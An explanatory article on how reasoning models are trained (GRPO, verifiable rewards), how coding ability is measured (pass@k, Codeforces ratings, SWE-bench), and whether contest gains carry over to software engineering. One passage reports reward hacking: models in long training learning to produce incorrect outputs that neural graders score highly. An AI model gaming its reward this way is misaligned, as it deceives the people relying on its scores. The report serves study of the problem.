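# Reasoning models and programming: gains on contest problems and in practical software engineering

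## How reasoning models are trained and how programming ability is measured

A reasoning model is a large language model that its developer has trained, by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before giving an answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), opened by reporting that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests. Contest problems are short, self-contained puzzles, whereas most professional programming consists of changing a large body of existing code without breaking it. Researchers and developers have argued ever since about how far skill at contest problems carries over to professional work. Much of that argument depends on how developers train these models and what the published scores measure.

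o1 itself is now history. OpenAI has retired its sibling versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, from the interface it sells to developers, and lists o1 as deprecated. The method has outlived the model. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a guide by the author of a textbook on the subject, treats most current language models as reasoning models.

### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

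A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can use only that small amount of computation. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Each extra token adds another round of computation, and later tokens can build on the partial results already in the text.

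At first, people got chains of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to a question, which was enough to raise scores. Developers then trained models to imitate worked solutions written by humans, which takes a great deal of human labour. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *DeepSeek-R1* that this also ties the model to human ways of solving a problem. Their paper, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an alternative in enough detail for others to copy. OpenAI's announcement of o1 mentions a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm and reports that the model's scores rose with more training and with more time spent thinking, but the company has not published the algorithm. DeepSeek's recipe has therefore become the standard account, though outsiders cannot say how closely o1's training resembled it.

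The general technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own output rather than by copying examples. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes without human judgement, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against tests.

In each round of training, the model receives a question and writes several complete answers, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the model chooses each token partly by chance. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-than-average answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The process then repeats with new questions.

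DeepSeek's algorithm for the comparison and the adjustment is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, it gives answer i an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If a model makes four attempts at a programming puzzle and only the first passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If three attempts had passed, each success would have received only about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73. A success therefore changes the model more when successes are rare in the group. When all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides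 no training signal about correctness. As a result, a model cannot learn in this way from problems that it never solves.

To adjust the model, GRPO takes the probability that the updated model assigns to an answer, divides it by the probability that the model assigned when it wrote the answer, and multiplies the ratio by the advantage. Training raises the average of these products. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO clips the ratio, so that pushing an answer's probability beyond a set range doesn't raise the average further, and subtracts a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. In their first experiment, Guo and colleagues updated that copy every 400 steps.

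An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues point out that long chains of thought make this prediction very hard, because the model may later revise or contradict its earlier steps. In their comparison on mathematics problems, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO, but only after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is mostly that it needs less tuning and no second network.

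That first experiment produced R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model with no training on human-written reasoning examples beyond any in the web pages and books in its data. Each step used 32 questions and 16 answers per question, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the chain of thought between the right markers, and DeepSeek did not grade the steps in between. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, and it began to go back over its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either change. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added several stages of imitation and further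 reinforcement learning, largely to make the output readable, since R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

Guo and colleagues did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks, because they had found that during long training a model learns to produce incorrect outputs that such a grader scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but their reliability depends on the tests they use. Codeforces does not publish all of its test data, so the DeepSeek team had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded inputs on which known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed known incorrect ones.

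The programming part of R1's training data consisted of 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes from real projects. But as of January 2025, R1's developers said they had made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each answer took too long, and that R1 had improved little on its predecessor in this area. Developers have since built training around software engineering. Raschka reports, for example, that the Chinese company Moonshot trained separate versions of its Kimi K3 model as coding agents.

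### Thinking longer and trying more often

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A user can increase it by letting the model write a longer chain of thought, or by putting the same question to the model many times and having a person or program choose among the answers. Both methods use more tokens. Within a chain of thought, the model can correct its earlier mistakes, whereas separate attempts can't draw on one another.

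On the AIME, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it voted by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Voting suits an exam whose answers are whole numbers, but it works poorly for code because two correct programs rarely match line for line. Programming systems therefore mostly choose among attempts by running tests.

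The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a given problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@64 of 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. During GRPO training, a group of 16 answers to that problem has only about a 28% chance of containing a correct one. Otherwise, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

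Evaluators can only estimate p. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on the early programming model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew n = 200 samples per problem and counted the number c that passed. They then estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible k-sample selections that contain at least one success. With 4 passes out of 200, it gives a pass@64 of about 79%. Plugging 2% into the simple formula gives 73%, and that formula runs low on average when p is an estimate.

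A benchmark's pass@k is an average over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@64 scores. A model with a pass@1 of 2% may solve every problem one time in fifty, or it may always solve 2% of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case its pass@64 is still 2%. Pass@k also assumes that the best sample can be identified. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of a system in which an oracle that knows the tests picks the best sample. Their strongest Codex variant solved 37.7% of a set of small Python exercises with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the oracle. When they instead chose the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the oracle.

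Most current models also let the user set how much they think. This setting, called reasoning effort, has values such as low, medium, high and max. Changing it leaves the model's parameters the same, whereas choosing a larger model switches to different parameters. The effort setting is often implemented as a line of text in the instructions before the user's question, as in gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models. That line would have little effect on a model that had not been trained with it.

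Raschka describes several ways to make a model respond to an effort setting. The most direct is to penalize tokens during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with the desired effort written into the instructions as a number between 0 and 1, and with a penalty per token that fell as that number rose. The company has not disclosed the formula, but the reward is roughly correctness minus the penalty per token times the length. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the penalty at low effort is one point per 50,000 tokens. A correct answer of 5,000 tokens then earns 0.9 and one of 20,000 tokens earns 0.6, so training favours the short one. If the penalty is a tenth as large at higher effort, they earn 0.99 and 0.96, and length matters little compared with the full point for being correct.

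Moonshot used a blunter reward for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one 0, but any answer that overran its token budget earned −1. The company first trained a max-effort version on a generous budget, then tightened the budget to produce high- and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, then trained a single model to imitate all nine versions. Other developers also use imitation. Alibaba's Qwen3 learned to turn its reasoning on and off from a mixture of examples with and without a chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how it trains its effort levels, but Raschka suspects it combines imitation with penalties for using tokens.

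Moonshot found with an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, that training against a fixed token budget can leave a model unable to benefit from extra thinking when the budget is later raised. It therefore alternated training phases with and without a budget, which cut token use by 25 to 30% with little change in scores. When the same model is compared at low and high effort, a poor result at one setting may reflect how the developer trained the model as much as the amount of thinking.

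### Contest problems and ratings

In an invented contest problem, the input is a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, each between minus one billion and one billion. The program must print the length of the longest run of consecutive numbers that adds up to zero. It has one second to run and can use up to 256 megabytes of memory. For the list 3, −1, −2, 5, the answer is 3.

The obvious program tries every stretch, but a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion of them, far too many to check in one second. The problem's limits are set to rule this program out. A faster program keeps a running total as it goes through the list. If the total has the same value at two points, the numbers between them add up to zero, so a single pass that records where each total first appeared is enough. This solution takes about fifteen lines, and writing it requires only the problem statement and some knowledge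 of algorithms. An automatic judge then runs the program on test inputs that the contestant cannot see and fails it if any output is wrong or late.

Contest organisers put a lot of work into those inputs. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a benchmark of recent contest problems, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how a coordinator and at least two expert testers probe the test data for weaknesses until no known wrong or slow solution passes. The researchers collect each problem while its contest is still running, before any solutions appear online. They do this to avoid contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data.

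A percentage of problems solved says little unless one knows how hard they were. Codeforces therefore gives ratings to problems and people on one scale, adapted from the Elo system in chess. For a problem of difficulty d and a solver of rating R,

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

*Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses this formula and each problem's official difficulty to estimate ratings for models. A problem's difficulty d is the rating R at which a solver has a 50% chance of solving it. Every 400 points by which R exceeds d multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a solver rated 2000 has a 91% chance on a problem rated 1600 and a 9% chance on one rated 2400. Zheng and colleagues treat problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and anything above as hard. A contestant rated 2700 ranks above roughly 99.9%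 of contestants.

A model's rating can also come from its place in contests against people. *When Elo Lies* (2026) gives the calculation, which adds up each human entrant's probability of finishing ahead of a competitor rated r, then searches for the r at which the sum matches the model's actual place. Against opponents rated 1200, 1600 and 2000, a competitor rated 1600 should expect 0.09 + 0.5 + 0.91 = 1.5 of them to finish ahead. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the same idea but looks for the rating that makes the observed placings most likely, and averages so that large contests don't outweigh small ones.

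Allowing repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's rating. By the formula, a 2% chance of solving a problem corresponds to a rating about 680 points below the problem's difficulty. With 64 independent attempts and a judge to confirm the correct one, the chance rises to 73%, which corresponds to a rating about 170 points above the difficulty, a gain of roughly 850 points. A model's rating therefore means little without the number of submissions that the evaluators allowed.

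### Repository tasks and how SWE-bench grades them

The next example, also invented, is a bug report for a program that sends invoices. The full report reads: "The spreadsheet export shows the wrong date for our customers in Auckland. An invoice issued at nine in the morning on 3 March comes out as 2 March." The program stores times in UTC, the world reference time, and Auckland is thirteen hours ahead of it in March. A small helper function, in one of a thousand files, cuts off the time of day before converting to the customer's time zone. The export calls this helper without passing the time zone along. The module that e-mails payment reminders calls it too, and its author noticed the wrong dates years ago and quietly added a day for customers in New Zealand. A proper fix changes the helper, the export and the reminders. A programmer who changes only the helper and the export will fix the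 reported bug but put the wrong date in every reminder sent to Auckland.

In a repository-level task, the difficulty lies in finding the relevant code and learning what depends on it, rather than in devising a clever algorithm. The term comes from the repository, the folder where a project keeps its code and history.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the standard test of such work, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the pull requests that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue text is 195 words long and the codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files,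 while the human fix changes 33 lines in 1.7 files.

The model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. It does not see the tests that will grade it. The evaluators apply the patch and run two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check that the issue is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass, so they check that the patch has broken nothing else. In the Auckland case, a new test would export the invoice and look for 3 March, and an old test would check the date in a reminder. The half-finished repair passes the new test but fails the old one, so the task counts as unresolved, because SWE-bench gives no partial credit. Its main metric, the resolution rate, is the share of tasks on which the patch passes every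 test.

A project's developers write these tests to check the particular change they have just made, whereas contest organisers write theirs to accept any correct program. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which the hidden test required a warning message in exact words that appeared nowhere in the issue. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded a task if even one of them found a serious fault. That removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder, and this set soon replaced the original in most reports. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

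*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be harder. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories: 731 are public, 858 are kept back by the company Scale AI to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. For the public and held-back groups, Deng and colleagues chose projects under licences that discourage companies from using the code in commercial products, hoping that this would keep it out of training data. They excluded trivial edits, and the average human fix runs to 107 lines across 4.1 files. Grading again uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. To guard against hidden demands like the scikit-learn one, human writers added a list of requirements to each issue and, where the tests call new functions, the names that those functions must have. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification, as Deng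 and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't test whether it can work out what a vague request means.

In 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) puts the top score on SWE-bench Verified at 97% by September 2026. OpenAI has withdrawn its support for both Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026) and its fellow successor Pro (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*) after audits found many faulty tasks in each.

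### Agents and scaffolds

Jimenez and colleagues' first experiments show why a language model without tools struggles to work on a repository. A codebase of 438,000 lines was too long for a model to read at once, so they used a keyword search to pick files and included those in the prompt. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. The model could not look for other files and had only one attempt at a patch.

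An agent is a model that acts in a loop. It writes its reasoning and a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the model's text, and the model writes the next step. On the Auckland bug, an agent might search the code for "export", open two files, write a short script that reproduces the wrong date, edit the helper, run the existing tests, and look for the cause when the reminder test fails. The full record of thoughts, commands and outputs on one task is called a trajectory. An agent's chain of thought comes in many short pieces between actions, and the model can run the code to check a guess about it.

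The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions and runs the loop. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) contrasts SWE-agent and OpenHands with Agentless. SWE-agent gives the model commands designed for moving around and editing a repository, and OpenHands is a similar but more general platform. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with fixed stages in which the model locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair. OpenAI noted that the same GPT-4 model scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. No design is best for every task. Agentless was the best open-source scaffold in OpenAI's 2024 tests on Verified, but Deng and colleagues found that it had trouble with edits across several files and ran SWE-Bench Pro using SWE-agent, with a limit of 50 turns per task.

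A resolution rate therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. To compare models alone, the maintainers of SWE-bench run each one in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line and a simple loop. They warn against comparing results across its major versions, whose scores may not match. Version 1 read commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 receives them through a tool-calling interface.

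## The view that reasoning gains carry over from contests to software engineering

Proponents of this view expect that when reasoning makes a model better at contest problems, it also makes the model better at ordinary programming. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) made the fullest case for it. According to this view, reinforcement learning teaches a model to break a task into parts, notice its own errors and drop an approach that isn't working. These habits are as useful for fixing a broken web application as for solving a puzzle. If that is right, more reinforcement learning should raise scores on both contests and software projects.

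OpenAI tested this on a series of its own models, from GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, through o1-preview and o1 to an early version of their successor, o3. It also tested o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training for one contest.

### Codeforces ratings from GPT-4o to o3

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
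| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

The rating formula gives GPT-4o about a 1% chance of solving a problem rated 1600 and o3 a more than 99% chance. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the 200 best active contestants on the site, though the very best humans were still well ahead of it.

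OpenAI estimated these ratings by simulating 12 contests for stronger contestants, held between December 2023 and August 2024, and working out where each model would have placed among the human entrants. All 12 took place after the training data cut-off, and OpenAI also ran a search to confirm that the models had not seen the problems. Each model could submit ten programs per problem, and it solved the problem if any of them passed the full set of tests.

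Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once. To account for this, OpenAI gave o3 the median score, on each problem it solved, of the humans who had solved that problem with the same number of failed submissions. The rating would have been higher if OpenAI had used o3's real speed on a very large cluster of computers.

The number of attempts inflates o3's rating more. The model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose which ten to submit. On one problem rated 1700, only nine of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have had about an 8% chance of including one of the nine, but the scoring function found one on its fourth submission. The rating of 2724 therefore measures o3 combined with a scoring function and more than a thousand attempts per problem, and someone who asks the model once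 gets weaker performance. Its strengths also differ from a human's. It got 690 of the 1,162 programs right on a problem rated 2900, but only one right on a problem rated 2000.

### How o1-ioi chose its submissions

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who get ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. The organisers divide each problem into subtasks, some of which restrict the input so that a simpler or slower program can earn part of the points. For the zero-sum problem described earlier, one subtask might cap the list at 1,000 numbers, so the obvious program that tries every stretch would be fast enough. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask.

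To build o1-ioi for the 2024 Olympiad, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and trained it to write and run programs in C++. Engineers then designed a procedure for deciding which programs to submit:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a version of the problem statement that covered only one of them.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. (In its account of the live contest, OpenAI gives 10,000 per problem.)
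3. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs and programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The system collected 256 inputs per subtask, each of which had passed at least 75% of the checks.
4. The system ran every candidate on those inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster. Correct programs usually end up together, while wrong ones tend to scatter.
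5. It scored each program with a learned scoring function and took points off for failing the public sample tests or the generated ones. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted. OpenAI had tuned the weights on problems from earlier Olympiads.
6. It went round the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster for each. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it could discard any candidate for a harder one that gave different answers on the easy inputs.

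With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Random choices from the same programs would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection procedure. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, which shows that the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal but the procedure had failed to select them.

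### What o3 did instead

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions per problem. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. OpenAI did not divide the problems into subtasks or cluster the programs.

OpenAI credits the improvement partly to a way of checking programs that o3 developed during reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then ran both on small inputs and compared their outputs. In OpenAI's published example, o3 generated random strings of up to four letters as the inputs. On the zero-sum problem, it could check its single-pass program against one that tries every stretch of a ten-number list.

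This is the most important result for the carry-over view because a model that has learned to test its own work might do so anywhere it can run code, whereas people had built o1-ioi's checks around the rules of one contest. But the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI ran o3 after the contest, using a later version than the one it had rated on Codeforces, with newer training data. o3 also still needed about a thousand attempts per problem.

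### The same models on software projects

OpenAI used two sets of tasks to test software engineering. One of them, HackerRank Astra, has 65 multi-file projects that use common web-development tools such as React, Django and Node.js. It has no public test cases, which rules out selection procedures like o1-ioi's. On the first attempt, o1 solved 63.92% of the projects and passed an average of 75.80% of the tests. OpenAI reports that o1 improved on o1-preview by 3.03% and that o1-preview had improved on GPT-4o by 9.98%. If those are percentage points, GPT-4o solved about 51%. OpenAI gave no Astra score for o3.

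The other set was SWE-bench Verified, where o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

These gains track the Codeforces ratings surprisingly well. The three steps from GPT-4o to o3 added 450, 415 and 1,051 rating points. At each step, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by between 1.8 and 2.2 points per 100 rating points, as one would expect if a single improvement were driving both scores. But three comparisons are very few, and Astra doesn't fit the pattern as well, since o1-preview's gain there was about three times o1's for a similar rise in rating. The two scales also don't settle the separate dispute over whether the contest gain was larger than the engineering gain.

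The SWE-bench result leaves more room for doubt, because some of the 22.8-point gain may come from better tools or from training in how to use them, and the published results can't separate that from better reasoning. OpenAI tested o1-preview with Agentless, a fixed-stage scaffold, because it had not trained the model to run code or edit files. The paper doesn't say clearly whether o3 used the same scaffold, but it does describe o3 running and revising its own code during contests.

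OpenAI gave each model five tries at producing a patch and marked the task as failed if all five failed, but it didn't define a failed try. If a try failed only when the model produced no usable patch, the scores are close to ordinary single-attempt scores. If it failed when the patch didn't pass the hidden tests, they are pass@5 scores, and a model with a 20% chance of fixing a given bug would get credit for it 67% of the time. The same rule applied to every model, so it probably distorts the gains less than the scores. The benchmark's faulty tasks are another reason to give the scores less weight than the gains.

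There is also a little evidence that people, as well as automatic judges, see the improvement in coding. For the o1 announcement, OpenAI showed human trainers unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts and asked which they preferred. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not in some kinds of writing. However, they were comparing single answers, not changes to a large codebase.

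A series of OpenAI's general-purpose models improved on both contest problems and software engineering tasks, with no selection procedure built for the engineering tasks. OpenAI concluded that these results proved that better reasoning applies to real software engineering, which is too strong. Because o3 differed from o1 in more than one way, the results don't show that learning to solve contest problems caused the engineering gains. To test that, OpenAI would have had to train two copies of a model, one with contest problems and one without, and compare them on repositories.

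### Why a small gain in reliability could matter more on long tasks

Fixing a bug in a large codebase can take an agent dozens of steps. If it has to get 50 steps right, never repairs a mistake and has a 98% chance of success at each step, it completes the task 36% of the time (0.98^50). At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time, so an improvement that would hardly show on a short test makes a large difference on a long task.

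Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps H that a model can take before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here p is the chance of getting one step right and ln is the natural logarithm. For a success rate of one half, H is about 34 steps when p is 98%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Once a model is fairly reliable, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can handle. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the length of software task that leading models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to explain how such growth can continue even while the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

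For the carry-over view, this means that reasoning doesn't have to teach a model anything specific about repositories, because fewer mistakes per step would be enough. But the formula assumes that p stays constant, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The experimenters supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

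Without a chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To look for other causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors this record contained, the more likely the model was to make another at turn 100. Larger models handled long text better but were still prone to this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than the simple formula suggests.

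Reasoning models did much better. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of it. Or the model may start afresh each turn because the thinking from earlier turns has been removed from the text. When the researchers removed earlier turns from the history of non-thinking models, self-conditioning also fell, which gives the second explanation some support.

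The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle four words. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, those two results correspond to accuracies of about 99.95% and 99.99% per step, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points per step would account for a fivefold difference in length. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped only slightly.

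This is good evidence that training a model to reason makes it more reliable over many simple steps, but weaker evidence about software. Adding up numbers doesn't require finding the right file or choosing between designs, and Sinha and colleagues describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including online shopping and simulated household chores, but none involved programming.

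The assumption that nobody repairs mistakes is also too pessimistic for software, where a compiler or a failing test exposes many of them. An agent that gets 98% of steps right and fixes half of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none. If the first agent fixes nine in ten, it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks. A habit of checking, like o3's, could therefore help more than getting more steps right initially. It doesn't help with mistakes that no check reveals, such as misreading what the user wanted.

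### The contest record in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI published its paper, the best humans still beat its models at contests, but that changed within about 18 months. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 Olympiad. A year earlier, o1-ioi had finished in the middle of the field.

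At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems, with no partial credit. OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the same time limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last, which no human team solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, including one that no human team solved, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

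The Japanese site AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, in which contestants spend hours improving a program for an open-ended problem, such as an optimisation task with no known best answer. This is probably the contest format closest to development work, although it still has a complete specification and an automatic score. In the 2025 finals, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. The Japanese company Sakana AI later reported that its agent had won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using several companies' models and $1,300 of computation.

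In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. For the heuristic division, the organisers had picked a problem that they expected to favour humans. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best of the 12 human finalists, none of whom solved the third or fifth problem. The system solved the fourth after about three hours and several failed attempts, The Decoder reports.

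*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that scored 535.4 out of 600 at the International Olympiad in Informatics in August, while the contest was under way. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to both the paper and Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). NVIDIA's entry was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The system kept to the contestants' time limit, had no internet access and made no more than 50 submissions per problem, but it ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's processors.

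Small models have improved too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token. The model scored 439.28 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, just above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

These victories support the carry-over view more strongly if the winning models were not specialised for contests. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems for particular contests. One of its researchers told the AtCoder audience that the winning model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, with a small harness that let it use more computation. A general-purpose model can therefore beat the world's best contestants, which makes it harder to dismiss contest skill as the product of narrow training. But the victories don't show how much contest training adds to engineering skill.

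NVIDIA's system was much more specialised and relied on much of the hand-designed selection that o3 had seemed to make unnecessary. In each round, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the judge's scores to guide the next round. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000. With a general version of this procedure, one of NVIDIA's models went from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth on the 2025 problems. For the live contest, NVIDIA compressed its model to run 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. This trade made sense because the contest allows 50 scored submissions, but a programmer who sends a patch to a colleague can't count on that many attempts.

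Reinforcement learning also contributed less here than OpenAI's account would suggest. NVIDIA's smaller model scored 130 points on the 2025 problems before any contest training. Training it to imitate chains of thought from another company's reasoning model raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning on contest problems added only 11 more. The larger model that competed in 2026 had no such reinforcement learning stage, partly because of the cost. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

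## The view that the gains belong mainly to self-contained, checkable problems

OpenAI's reasoning models improved at both contests and software projects, but by different amounts. One interpretation is that long reasoning mostly helps with problems that state everything the solver needs and whose solutions a program can check. Contest problems fit that description much better than changes to a large codebase. On this view, o1 did improve at software, but only a little, and the gains would have stayed small if developers had kept training mainly on puzzles.

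### Putting both gains on one scale

Rating points and percentages are different units, but both convert into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is convenient for measuring gains because a step of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same amount. Rearranging the rating formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(10) × (R − d) / 400

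where P is the chance that a solver rated R solves a problem of difficulty d. When R rises, the gain in log-odds is the same whatever d is. The 865 rating points between GPT-4o and o1 in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* are worth 5.0 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of solving any given problem by about 145. On a problem of difficulty 1300, GPT-4o would have about a 6% chance and o1 about a 90% chance.

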